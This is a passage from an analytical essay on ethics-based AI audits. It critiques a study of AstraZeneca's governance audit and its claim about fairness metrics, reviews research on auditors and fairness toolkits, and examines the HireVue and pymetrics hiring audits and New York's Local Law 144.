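The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, the equivalent of three or four people working full time. Mökander's thesis includes both the auditors' and the employees' time in this figure. In the companion article, Mökander and colleagues attribute all 2,000 hours to AstraZeneca's employees and treat the auditors' services as an extra cost. If the article is right, the audit took more than 2,000 hours in total.

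About four full-time staff also worked on putting AI governance into practice during 2020 and 2021. At 1,700 hours a year each, one year of their work comes to 6,800 hours, more than three times the hours spent on the audit. A smaller company that bought only the audit would have few people to prepare for it or to act on its results.

The audit was also fairly light, and testing models or covering every project would have cost more. For comparison, Mökander and Floridi cite the European Commission's estimate that certifying one system under the proposed AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or 10 to 14 per cent of its development cost. The comparison is loose because AstraZeneca paid for a review of its governance and a sample of projects, not for the certification of a single system.

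They argue that companies still have a clear incentive to pay for audits. Fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design, so an audit that finds problems early could save money. That is plausible, but they give no example of a problem that AstraZeneca's auditors caught early, and so no evidence that the audit saved the company money.

### The argument about metrics

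Mökander and Floridi begin their discussion of metrics by arguing that ethics-based audits should include them, to measure the behaviour of companies and of the systems they build. They reason that companies that invest in AI governance want to show that it has improved something, and that people who make ethical decisions need a baseline.

They then list familiar difficulties with metrics: Goodhart's law applies, a fairness score may poorly reflect how people experience unfairness, and some definitions of fairness are incompatible. They conclude that the right metrics depend on the type of audit. AstraZeneca had a process audit, so its metrics were meant to measure how far teams followed good software development practice and had appropriate safeguards.

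The auditors collected this information by asking open questions about how and why teams had built particular systems, rather than using a checklist of yes-or-no questions. One auditor told the researchers that the best information came from listening to the answers and following them up, not from "a pre-curated list of questions". Mökander and Floridi still see some value in checklists, despite the danger of box-ticking.

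One of the published questions is whether the company has rules about when and how it uses AI. A manager could just answer "yes", so the auditor would have to ask what happened the last time a project broke a rule.

According to Mökander and Floridi, the audit was most fruitful when the auditors and the company's experts discussed different ways to measure a model's properties. These discussions made people question their assumptions about ideas such as fairness and transparency. To take an invented example, a team that measures a diagnostic model by its overall accuracy might have to explain why it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and so discover a judgement it didn't know it had made.

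From these observations they conclude that the primary purpose of metrics in putting AI governance into practice is to spark ethical deliberation, inform design choices and help people see the values embedded in a system, "not to decide whether a specific system is 'ethical' or not". They add that this view fits with using Pareto frontiers to make trade-offs that a company can justify in public, and they call for a guide on when and how to use different metrics.

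### Does the case support the conclusion?

The auditors didn't test any AI systems, so they had no chance to judge one by a metric. AstraZeneca's audit therefore can't show that a test result should never decide whether an AI system is used.

A process audit can still support a verdict on the company. Suppose the auditors had examined 15 projects and found that only 12 had a documented risk level, which the company's rules required for all of them. They could conclude that AstraZeneca had broken its own rule three times, and people could then discuss whether the three teams had misunderstood the rule or avoided it. The result would not show whether any of the 15 systems treated patients fairly. Mökander and Floridi themselves think process audits are well suited to verifying claims about a company's quality management. They reject the question of whether a particular system is "ethical",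 which this audit could not have answered, but whether a company follows its own rules also calls for a verdict.

Most of the deliberation they describe also came from open questions rather than metrics. In the discussions they found most fruitful, people were debating what to measure, not responding to a result. They don't name any metric the auditors used or report any values, so readers can't trace a discussion back to a number. The evidence supports the narrower claim that arguing about how to measure something can expose assumptions. An audit could get that benefit and then use the chosen metric to reach a verdict. In fact, another of the auditors' published questions was what evidence could determine whether a system was fair or robust.

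The other two purposes have even less support. Mökander and Floridi describe no system whose design changed because of a metric and no embedded value that was found through one. One employee said the work had "pushed me to think about my project in different ways", but meant work with AstraZeneca's own AI ethics and governance team, not with the auditors or their metrics. A good internal adviser might have had the same effect without an audit.

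Mökander's thesis lists the interview questions, one of which asked staff which methods or metrics people should use to assess their systems. The published findings quote none of the answers, and the only person they quote on how to gather information is the external auditor. The thesis also lists the 76 codes, or short labels, that Mökander used to sort the notes. Those about measuring progress include "fairness", "accuracy" and "visualisation", but none of the 76 is "deliberation". Mökander may have filed discussions of it under another code, but the conclusion still seems to be the researchers' interpretation of what they saw, not something that participants often said.

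This was also what Mökander and Floridi already believed. Months before the audit at AstraZeneca began, Mökander and colleagues had written in a 2021 article that auditors should prompt deliberation. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias, where researchers notice what they expect to find. They tried to limit it by alternating between the literature and their notes, but this is weak protection when the literature includes their own earlier work.

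AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although the university administered the money and both researchers state that the work was independent. According to the thesis, the company also saw a public-relations benefit in being associated with research on responsible AI. The study includes unflattering findings, such as that some employees had never heard of the compliance document, so it isn't mere promotion. But a company under audit has an obvious reason to prefer that metrics prompt discussion rather than decide whether its systems pass, so it is worth looking for the same result in studies that no auditee has funded.

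Mökander's presence may also have affected the audit. Managers and developers often asked him for advice, including on which metrics to use. He didn't give an opinion but directed them to sources on the available options. A company without an audit expert in the room might have discussed metrics less.

The companion article isn't independent confirmation, because Mökander and Floridi wrote it with three of the people responsible for AI governance at AstraZeneca. According to a footnote in its preprint, the employees shaped and drove the programme while the two academics observed it. The article also states the conclusion more cautiously, beginning with "perhaps", calling the matter "a question of mindset", and saying that the main purpose of performance indicators is to spark debates that inform design. This reads as advice to managers who don't know how to measure ethics, which is what one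 case can reasonably offer.

It's unclear how far the advice applies elsewhere. In the companion article, Mökander and colleagues call AstraZeneca's situation "highly representative" of firms that have adopted ethical principles. But they also explain why drug companies are unusually well placed to govern AI: they have long experience of sensitive data, face strict laws and have a strong reason to avoid regulatory trouble. A young software company may have none of these, and its developers might not take an open question seriously. In the thesis, Mökander is more careful and says that the case illustrates general points but doesn't prove them.

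The study doesn't measure whether the deliberation did any good, because the researchers chose to describe the difficulties of carrying out an audit rather than its effects on how AI systems behave. They didn't interview patients or other people outside the audit who were affected by the systems. To find out whether metrics improve systems by prompting discussion, a company could give half its project teams open questions alone and the other half the same questions with test results for their own models. Researchers could then compare the design changes each group made and check whether error rates fell.

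Mökander's recommendations give measurement a larger role than the famous sentence suggests. In the thesis, Mökander advises policymakers to standardise metrics and reporting formats so that people can compare systems, and says that an audit can assess how fair a system is by a specific metric. Mökander also recommends combining process audits with technical ones, because a process audit alone can't verify claims about AI systems. On this reading, the claim about metrics is mainly a warning against treating a score as proof that a system is ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni give better reasons for that warning than the AstraZeneca case does, and an auditor who accepts it can still fail a system that breaks a stated rule.

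If metrics are meant to start a discussion, somebody still has to choose which ones to use, and a team that measures only accuracy will probably discuss only accuracy. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), which deals with the choice of metrics for impact assessments, finds "no clear guidance" on this in ethics-based auditing. The guide that Mökander and Floridi asked for would have to cover how to choose metrics.

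### AstraZeneca since the audit

The company now uses AI on a much larger scale. According to Domino's *How AstraZeneca governs agentic AI at enterprise scale*, 60,000 employees use chat tools each month, and more than a dozen AI agents, which act without step-by-step permission, are in regular use. The company's earlier rules assumed that a person would make one request and get one answer, so they no longer worked once agents began to call other agents and access systems on people's behalf.

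Brian Dummann, who heads AI technology at AstraZeneca, says the company made structural changes after an internal AI audit with "eye-opening" results. The lessons include logging every action an agent takes and every permission it uses. Such logs could fill part of the gap the 2021 audit left, because an auditor could count how often an agent exceeded its permissions instead of asking a manager whether it ever did.

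In CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca's AI Strategy* (2025), Dummann said the company was merging its separate assessments for privacy, security and AI governance so that one form could cover several areas. Specialists would then decide where a project needed further review. The aim was to cut processes from weeks or months to hours or days, with employees making more of the initial decisions themselves. Merging the forms fits the companion article's advice to build on existing procedures and avoid duplicating them. The speed is harder to reconcile with the audit, where the best information came from patiently asking follow-up questions. A team that needs approval within hours may fill in the form without discussing what "fair" means.

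Both accounts present the company's own view. Domino sells software for managing AI, and the magazine's interviewer worked for Informatica, a data-management company. Neither account mentions the 2021 audit, so they don't show whether its discussions had a lasting influence. But the move to agents makes it harder to rely on deliberation alone. If the logs show that an agent is opening patient records without permission, somebody has to switch it off before the team discusses the values behind its design.

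## How do other companies use audits and metrics?

The AstraZeneca study covers only one company, and the researchers who followed the audit already believed that auditors should prompt deliberation. Studies of other companies only partly support the researchers' view of metrics. A metric can start a discussion when developers have the time, the training and someone to argue with, but many developers calculate it and move on if they like the result.

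### What auditors report

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people who carry out or coordinate AI ethics audits. The interviewees worked for 23 organisations in seven countries, including consultancies, software firms, law firms and an insurer. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five had internal auditors. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

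Most interviewees thought that companies wanted audits because of regulation. Of 324 remarks about motives, 104 concerned regulation and 69 concerned reputation. Interviewees mentioned the EU's AI Act more than any other law, but it was still a proposal, so clients were often preparing for rules that did not yet apply. Other clients called in an auditor after a public outcry. An auditor in Singapore said that companies which start out afraid of the press or regulators soon realise that they don't want to use models that aren't good enough.

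Schiff and colleagues found that the audits followed the same three stages as financial audits (planning, performing and reporting) and were weakest at reporting. Nearly every audit produced a technical report, but nearly all of these reports were for readers within the client. Publishing a version for customers or regulators was mostly an idea for the future, even though fear of regulators is a reason to want something to show them.

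In the planning stage, the auditor and the client negotiated what to examine, and the work then took from a few weeks to more than a year. Auditors mostly talked to data scientists, engineers, managers, and risk and compliance staff, and only a few sought out members of the public. They mainly identified risks and tested models, often for disparate impact. When fairness conflicted with accuracy, the client chose the threshold. At the hiring company, for example, the auditor might report impact ratios of 0.75 at the present cutoff and 0.82 at a lower one. The head of recruitment would then decide which was good enough, without applicants seeing either figure.

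Some auditors used their work to start conversations. One said a project's success was that it forced data scientists to talk to the compliance and management teams in language everyone understood. Another enjoyed telling a client that removing 20 features from a model and adjusting its settings had greatly reduced its disparate impact. This auditor used a metric to improve a design, one of the purposes Mökander and Floridi give for metrics, but the improvement did not require anyone to discuss the company's values. Work like this is close to consulting, and many interviewees admitted that what they did might not be "true" auditing. External auditors often hoped a client would keep them on as consultants.

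One internal auditor in Canada originally planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each system fair or not. "After I did some reading, I abandoned this idea," the auditor said. This decision agrees with Mökander and Floridi, but it was based on reading, not on seeing verdicts fail.

Schiff and colleagues also asked how auditors could tell whether an audit had succeeded. Many had no specific measure, and some had never considered the question. When they did, they mentioned finishing the report, raising awareness or seeing the client adopt their recommendations. The auditors' confidence in audits is therefore weak evidence that audits help, whether through discussion or through a grade.

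Many clients also lacked the records auditors needed. Auditors described companies that could not find their data or the people who had decided on trade-offs. If nobody at the hiring company remembers why the cutoff is 60 points, an auditor can't check the reason and the staff can't debate it.

### Developers with a fairness toolkit

Two studies watched people use fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate fairness metrics and can adjust a model to improve them. Watching people work with metrics gives more direct evidence than asking auditors about it afterwards. Both studies used AIF360, an IBM toolkit with about 70 metrics, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft.

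Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, observed eleven people from industry who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each first used about 650 records to build a model that predicted which students at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. They then spent half an hour exploring two toolkits, chose one and tried to apply it, thinking aloud.

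Seven of the eleven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting students into categories because both toolkits supported that better. The switch can affect who gets help, because a predicted grade shows how far a student is below the pass mark, while a label such as "needs tutoring" does not. Only two participants objected to letting the toolkits determine the problem.

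Seven participants tried to make the model fair by removing attributes such as sex, without considering that other attributes might reveal the same information. Most participants copied their code from the toolkits' tutorials, and only one of the eleven tried to reason about what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would imply. The group is so small that, even if it had been a random sample, the true share of developers who reason about their choice could be anywhere from under 1 to about 41 per cent.

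The participants avoided discussion because they had little time, not because they disliked it. Several wanted to consult experts in education or law before building anything, and several liked Fairlearn's charts, which would help them explain results to managers. But in a survey that Deng and colleagues ran alongside the interviews, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with one.

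Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had used one of the toolkits before. All 30 worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then took a tutorial on one toolkit and did a second task, which was to predict how much people would use medical services.

The toolkit prompted the newcomers to discuss whether their model's outputs could be unfair and how to trade off fairness metrics against one another and against accuracy. Before the tutorial, they did not naturally think about fairness. Experienced users also found the toolkits helpful for talking to colleagues who couldn't read code.

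But 12 of the 30 calculated every metric the toolkits offered without considering what it meant, then called a model satisfactory once certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. In effect, they gave their own model a verdict based on thresholds that nobody else had discussed. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with four of the nine people with some experience of fairness and two of the eleven most experienced.

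How participants had learned about fairness made a difference to how they thought about harm, but which toolkit they used made no notable difference. All ten participants who had learned through contact with researchers or with teams from several disciplines judged metrics by the particular use. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly from code looked at all the metrics without reflecting on what they meant.

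Newcomers also gave more credit to their conversation with the interviewer than to the toolkit. One said they would never have thought of some harms without the interviewer's questions. This supports the idea that people need discussion to make sense of metrics, but it weakens the comparison between the two tasks. The newcomers had both a tutorial and a researcher asking them questions, so it's unclear how much of the change came from the toolkit. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish which factors caused the differences.

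Employers also affected what participants could do about harms. Some participants investigated harms as volunteers, without time set aside for it. Participants often said that they could point out a harm, but that whoever had requested the model would decide whether to use it. A developer at the hiring company's vendor might have a good discussion about carers and still have to release the software as scheduled.

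The toolkits had no visible effect on whether people considered harms other than unfair outputs, such as harms from using a model for the task at all. *Harmful Impacts of ML*, a later paper by Balayn and Gadiraju, found that developers' concerns and practices followed no common standard. A team's discussions may therefore depend heavily on who is in it.

### Metrics and incentives across the industry

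*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Each toolkit study's lead author helped write the review, which covers their earlier work and the interviews with auditors, so it puts those studies in context but is not an independent check on them.

The review suggests that practice has improved since the toolkit studies, so the careless use of toolkits that researchers saw in 2022 may be less common now. In earlier research, fairness testing usually depended on a few motivated employees, some of whom discovered bias by accident. Since 2023, more studies have described regular testing procedures and specialised jobs. Some companies count documentation towards employees' performance targets.

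Studies as recent as 2025 still report practitioners who want to use fairness toolkits but don't understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity. The choice between these metrics can decide the result of an audit. The screening tool in the earlier example passed on equal opportunity but had a very low impact ratio. Someone who treats the two metrics as interchangeable can report whichever looks better without realising that there was a choice to make.

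More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The people who do this work often have to fit it into schedules and budgets that product teams set, which leaves time only for superficial tests. Many worry that their work is turning into box-ticking. Start-ups find it even harder than large technology companies to make time for this work.

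Practitioners in these studies describe four ways to win more support from management:

- make the work quicker and easier
- argue that it protects long-term profit and reputation
- show that customers are asking for it
- point to existing or expected laws

The last two put pressure on a company from outside. In two of the studies, for instance, work on explaining models gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it. This favours audits whose results outsiders can see and use, though not necessarily ones that end in a pass or a fail. In their review, Deng and colleagues also warn about arguments from profit, because companies may adopt fairness tools for publicity and leave the harm in place.

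People can also fail to discuss the numbers because they don't understand one another. Data scientists often lack training in explaining fairness results to managers and compliance staff, who struggle to translate policies into instructions for engineers. Some newer tools address this. In one study, AI developers and compliance specialists helped design a template for impact assessments, and users praised it for fitting the AI Act's requirements and the developers' normal work.

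Companies still tend to consult applicants and other outsiders late, if at all. Those that consult users mostly do so after settling the main features, and often through customer-support channels not designed for ethical questions. One survey in the review found that the US public gave higher priority to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did. Engineers and recruiters at the hiring company could therefore have a long, sincere discussion and still give too little weight to what applicants care about most.

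### Two new approaches from 2026

Some researchers are now designing audits that produce both a judgement and advice. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a prototype for outside assessors in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "assurance" to mean examining both how a system is built and what it does, at several points in its life, to improve it. They contrast this with audits, which they associate with finding fault after launch. Many ethics-based audits already fit their description of assurance, so the difference is partly a matter of terminology.

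The prototype has four parts, which the hiring company's assessor could use as follows:

- A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage, such as who approves the cutoff.
- An interview protocol has questions for each kind of stakeholder, including the people the system affects. The assessor would have to speak to applicants as well as engineers.
- A maturity matrix compares the development process and its results with best practice at every stage.
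- A report template includes recommendations for improving the system.

Outsiders can use the matrix to compare systems, and developers can use the recommendations as a starting point for discussion. Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the prototype is usable in different organisations and identifies problems specific to each system, but call for larger and longer studies. Because the researchers ran both trials themselves, the results don't show whether another assessor would reach the same findings.

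*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for auditing chatbots that help people shop online. Human auditors try to provoke harmful or misleading answers, while AI agents suggest prompts, flag possible failures and draft reports. In the first study, 71 auditors worked both with and without the agents' help. The average success rate of their attempts rose from 4.0 per cent without help to 14.2 per cent with it. However, the auditors frequently accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes, so the help may have made them think less about what counts as a failure.

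The second study had only four practitioners, who examined the resulting records. Besides a summary of failures, they needed to know what the auditors had covered, how they had produced each finding, and whether someone could repeat a successful attack after a fix. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents themselves. Four people can't show how common these needs are. But if an auditor writes that hiring software marks down applicants for career breaks, its developers need the pairs of CVs that revealed the problem. Once they have discussed and decided how the software should treat career breaks, they can submit the same pairs again to check whether it does so.

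### Comparing audits with and without a verdict

None of these studies compares audits that end in a verdict with audits that don't. Balayn and colleagues compared people with and without a toolkit, and Park and colleagues compared auditors with and without AI help. Most of the other evidence comes from interviews. Of the 161 studies in the 2026 review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews can show how people in companies think about metrics, but they are poor evidence of which kind of audit improves a system.

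The participants also chose to take part. Schiff and colleagues invited 100 auditors and interviewed 34. Balayn and colleagues recruited some of their unpaid volunteers through the toolkits' own online communities. People who give up an hour or two to talk about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so careless use of metrics may be more common than these studies suggest. Auditors also have a reason to call audits useful, since they make their living from them. Their admissions that they rarely measure success, or that they work partly as consultants, are more credible because such admissions go against their interests.

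A fairer test would be an experiment in which researchers gave many project teams the same measurements and open questions, but randomly chose half of the teams to also receive a pass-or-fail verdict. The teams would have to know from the start which kind of audit they were getting, because the prospect of failing may affect how they prepare and what they admit.

| What to measure | If verdicts help | If verdicts do harm |
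|---|---|---|
| Problems fixed within six months | Teams that can fail fix more of them | Teams that pass stop looking for problems |
| Results on new data and on metrics the audit didn't use | These improve along with the audited metrics | Only the audited metrics improve |
| Problems that staff disclose to the auditor | Staff disclose as many as in the other group | Staff disclose fewer, for fear of failing |
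| Choices of buyers who read the report | More buyers avoid the worse product | Buyers take "pass" to mean "ethical" |

This would need a lot of teams. Suppose 30 per cent of teams fix their main problem without a verdict and 50 per cent do so with one. Researchers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and more if teams in the same company influenced one another. Interviews and document reviews on that scale would be very expensive, given how much time AstraZeneca's audit alone took. Automated tests of software that many employers use would cost much less per team.

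Companies might also refuse to take part if a random draw could lead to a published "fail". They would accept a private verdict more readily, but testing private verdicts would leave out the pressure from customers and regulators that supporters of verdicts rely on.

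## What have audits of hiring software achieved?

Nobody has run that experiment, but hiring software offers examples of both audits that give a verdict and audits that prompt deliberation. In 2020, two American vendors, HireVue and pymetrics, each paid outsiders to audit their products. HireVue's auditors worked mainly through discussion, while pymetrics' auditors ran a pass-or-fail test. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish impact ratios, without setting a minimum acceptable ratio.

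### The HireVue audit

HireVue's software scores job candidates on recorded interviews and short games. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that the company, whose clients included Walmart and Goldman Sachs, hired Cathy O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, after critics said the software's video analysis was biased.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of the software, the ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored each candidate in eight areas, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. The employer invited the top candidates to an in-person interview, rejected the bottom ones and had a human reviewer assess the rest.

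ORCAA called the audit "an extended conversation" that it helped to facilitate and document. Its staff read HireVue's documents, used interviews to fill in an Ethical Matrix, picked out the most pressing concerns and worked with HireVue on a list of remedies. They consulted people including HireVue's own teams, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that ORCAA had also interviewed job candidates, but ORCAA's list of those it consulted includes no candidates, only organisations that represent them.

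ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data. HireVue said it had not limited the auditors' access and that they had chosen to focus on how the software affected people. The company already had its own pass-or-fail test, under which it would not release an assessment if the gap between two groups' pass rates was both large, by the four-fifths rule and related measures, and unlikely to be due to chance. ORCAA described this test but did not rerun it.

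HireVue changed the design of its software through a combination of conversation and measurement. About 5 per cent of video answers contained too little for the software to score, so HireVue sent them to a human reviewer. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened more often to some ethnic groups than to others, largely because minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the software score them, and the gap in referrals closed. Closing the gap doesn't show that minority candidates were better off, because a person might have treated a short answer more kindly than the software did.

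By December 2020, seven months after the audit, ORCAA had listed 20 steps that HireVue had taken, begun or planned. HireVue had finished or begun six of them before the audit and completed four since. The other ten were in progress or planned. ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of these steps without verifying it.

### What HireVue announced

On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that, according to ORCAA's audit, its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Those words come first among ORCAA's main findings, followed by a statement that ORCAA had found no operational risks for clients. ORCAA therefore wrote the verdict itself, and HireVue quoted it without the accompanying limits.

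ORCAA had warned that its audit was not comprehensive and that the case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had encouraged the company to pick a challenging case, because one can learn more from hard cases. But the press release called the same case "representative". It named the assessment ORCAA had audited but didn't mention that ORCAA had not checked the remedies.

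The quotation also changed slightly. ORCAA wrote "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones. The press release replaced "The" with "HireVue" in square brackets. Zuloaga's blog post from the same day, *Industry leadership* (2021), put "The HireVue assessments" inside the quotation marks without brackets. A hurried reader could take either version to cover everything the company sold, including the custom assessments that ORCAA had not looked at.

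HireVue defended itself by saying that it had published the report and specified the scenario. Zuloaga added that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That may be true, but it was HireVue's opinion, and the announcement did not indicate that the auditor had been more cautious. The report was also not quite as public as HireVue implied, since readers had to sign a legal agreement to see its eight pages, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

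Other auditors were annoyed. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors algorithms, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". The trade newsletter HR Brew reported in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that, overall, ORCAA said HireVue had "passed its audit", though it mentioned that the audit was not comprehensive. ORCAA's report contains no statement that HireVue passed.

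Audit washing means using an audit to appear responsible without the scrutiny that the word implies. HireVue's announcement is a mild example, and it shows why Goodman and Trehu, in their German Marshall Fund report on the subject, worried about audits without clear standards. Without such standards, ORCAA could call its conversation an audit, and readers could assume that somebody had tested the software. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* suggests that under clear standards ORCAA's work might count only as a case study or a review.

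The audit was more useful than the announcement, since HireVue changed its product during and after the audit. But an auditor who prefers discussion to grades can't assume that the client does too. If one sentence in the report sounds like a pass, the client will probably quote it. An auditor could reduce this risk by stating the limits of a finding in the same sentence as the finding, or by reserving the right to approve any public statement about it.

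### The pymetrics audit

The start-up pymetrics sold a screening tool based on 12 games. Between 50 and 100 of an employer's best employees played the games, and a model learned what set them apart from a sample of other players. Applicants then played the same games, and the model recommended those who most resembled the successful employees.

The company said that it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release, using past players who had volunteered their race and gender, usually more than 10,000 of them. If no model passed, it released none. In summer 2020 a team from Northeastern University checked this claim. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, report five questions:

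| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the source code | Yes, for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or gender to score people? | Read the code that trains them | No, only the later fairness test uses this information |
| Can bad data get a biased model past the test? | Built malicious datasets to try it | No, every route through the code led to the test |
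| Could human error let a biased model through? | Examined the release procedure | Two data scientists must complete a checklist before each release |
| Does cleaning the data distort the test? | Analysed how the software fills in missing results | It affected groups differently, but not enough to matter to the test |

The auditors concluded that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to a long list of limits. LaCroix and Luccioni's argument does not undermine this verdict, because the auditors did not call the software ethical.

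*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the peer-reviewed version by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, calls this a "cooperative audit", in which outsiders examine a willing company's system with inside access. Because pymetrics was paying, the auditors took precautions. The money went to the university as a grant, did not depend on the result and arrived before the company saw the findings. The company did not know in advance which tests the auditors would run. It would have 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could publish their findings. The auditors also put the contract and budget online.

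The auditors still depended partly on pymetrics. They received one complete project with its data and the working files of six others. Pymetrics selected those six, and says it chose five of them at random. The auditors assumed good faith, although they watched a live demonstration to confirm that the company used the same process in practice. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the peer-reviewed version, but according to a footnote, they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

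Brookings judged the pymetrics audit much more thorough than HireVue's and noted that the academics who did it had other sources of income. Two audits aren't enough to show that income made the difference, since the teams also had different skills and goals. Brookings also noted that the auditors did not disclose the bias statistics for finished models. Outsiders learned that the models passed the 0.8 threshold, but not whether a typical ratio was 0.81 or 0.99. An employer comparing pymetrics with a rival would have needed the figures as well as the verdict.

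### What a pass left out

Before the audit began, Wilson and colleagues agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or the groups to which it applied the rule. They also agreed not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. That omission could matter a great deal, as an invented example shows:

| Applicants selected | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
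| White | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

The impact ratio is 1 by race and 1 by gender. But the tool selects 30 per cent of Black women and white men, compared with 50 per cent of Black men and white women, a ratio of 0.6.

The cutoff matters as well. The company tested its models with the top 50 per cent and the top 30 per cent of scores counting as a pass, but clients could set their own cutoffs. A small difference between groups' average scores lowers the impact ratio more when fewer applicants pass. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by 0.15 standard deviations, which is a small gap. The ratio is about 0.89 if the employer accepts the top half and 0.84 if it accepts the top 30 per cent, so the model passes both times. If the employer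 accepts only the top 5 per cent, as a popular employer might, the ratio falls to about 0.73.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledged this kind of limit and made no claims about customised models. They also did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use, which would show how real applicants had fared. An employer who read only that the software had "passed" would not know about these limits.

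### Does the tool measure anything relevant to the job?

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, make the more basic objection that auditors who measure a tool's performance tend not to ask whether the tool can provide the knowledge it is claimed to provide. They cite the pymetrics audit as an example of an audit limited to a narrow set of concerns, and criticise the metrics of Brown and colleagues for neglecting the wider social and historical setting.

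Their clearest example is software that claims to detect trustworthiness from a person's face in a video interview. An auditor could show that the software gives men and women equal scores and works exactly as intended. But the science behind such claims has largely failed to hold up, so the intention itself is unsound, and applicants treated equally could still lose a job because of a meaningless test.

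A coin toss, for example, would have an impact ratio close to 1 with enough applicants, and it would use no information about race or gender. It would fail the minimum standard of prediction that pymetrics set for its models, but Wilson and colleagues did not investigate whether success in the games was related to success at work. ORCAA considered accuracy, but only by asking whether HireVue's software gave the scores that trained human reviewers or established psychological tests would have given. If the reviewers were wrong about what makes a good employee, the software could do well on this measure by repeating their mistakes.

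Sloane and colleagues propose a table with seven entries for each tool. Most are practical, such as the tool's goal, its data and the stage of hiring at which employers use it. The last two are the assumption that makes the tool seem useful and the intellectual history of that assumption. For pymetrics, they state the assumption as "gameplay is a predictor of job success" and trace it to eugenics, in particular the idea that ability is innate and tests can reveal it.

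The history is a good reason to be suspicious of the games, but an idea with ugly origins may still predict how well people do a job. Testing whether the games work requires comparing applicants' scores with their later performance.

The best reply to the objection is that job relevance can also be audited, though perhaps not by the same people. Wilson and colleagues wrote that evaluating it was beyond their abilities as computer scientists. HireVue commissioned a separate audit of its occupational psychology and published it with a section on the evidence about fairness and test bias (HireVue, 2021). So the objection applies to auditors who stop at fairness metrics, not to the metrics themselves. A narrow audit is acceptable if its readers know that it is narrow and somebody else audits what it leaves out.

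Under the US Guidelines, an employer mainly has to validate a selection procedure when it has an adverse impact, so if a tool passes the four-fifths test, employers may never check what it measures. Burrows warns that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. If a tool rejects them at the same rate in every group, an impact ratio won't reveal the problem. Validation is also difficult because, as Sloane and colleagues point out, reliable measures of an applicant's likely success are still hard to find.

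### New York's law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates or choose employees for promotion. Employers have three main duties, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains:

- An independent auditor has to test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity.
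- The employer has to post a summary of the latest results on its website.
- Candidates in the city have to receive notice that the employer will use such a tool, and what it assesses.

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the groups' selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor uses scoring rates, the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must include combinations of sex and race, so it would expose the invented tool that disadvantages Black women. But scoring rates compare groups only at the median. The model in the bell-curve example would have a ratio of 0.89 even if the employer interviewed only the top 5 per cent.

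Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites complaints about employers that fail to get an audit, post the results or give notice, but it doesn't list a bad result as grounds for complaint. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, though it might face a discrimination claim.

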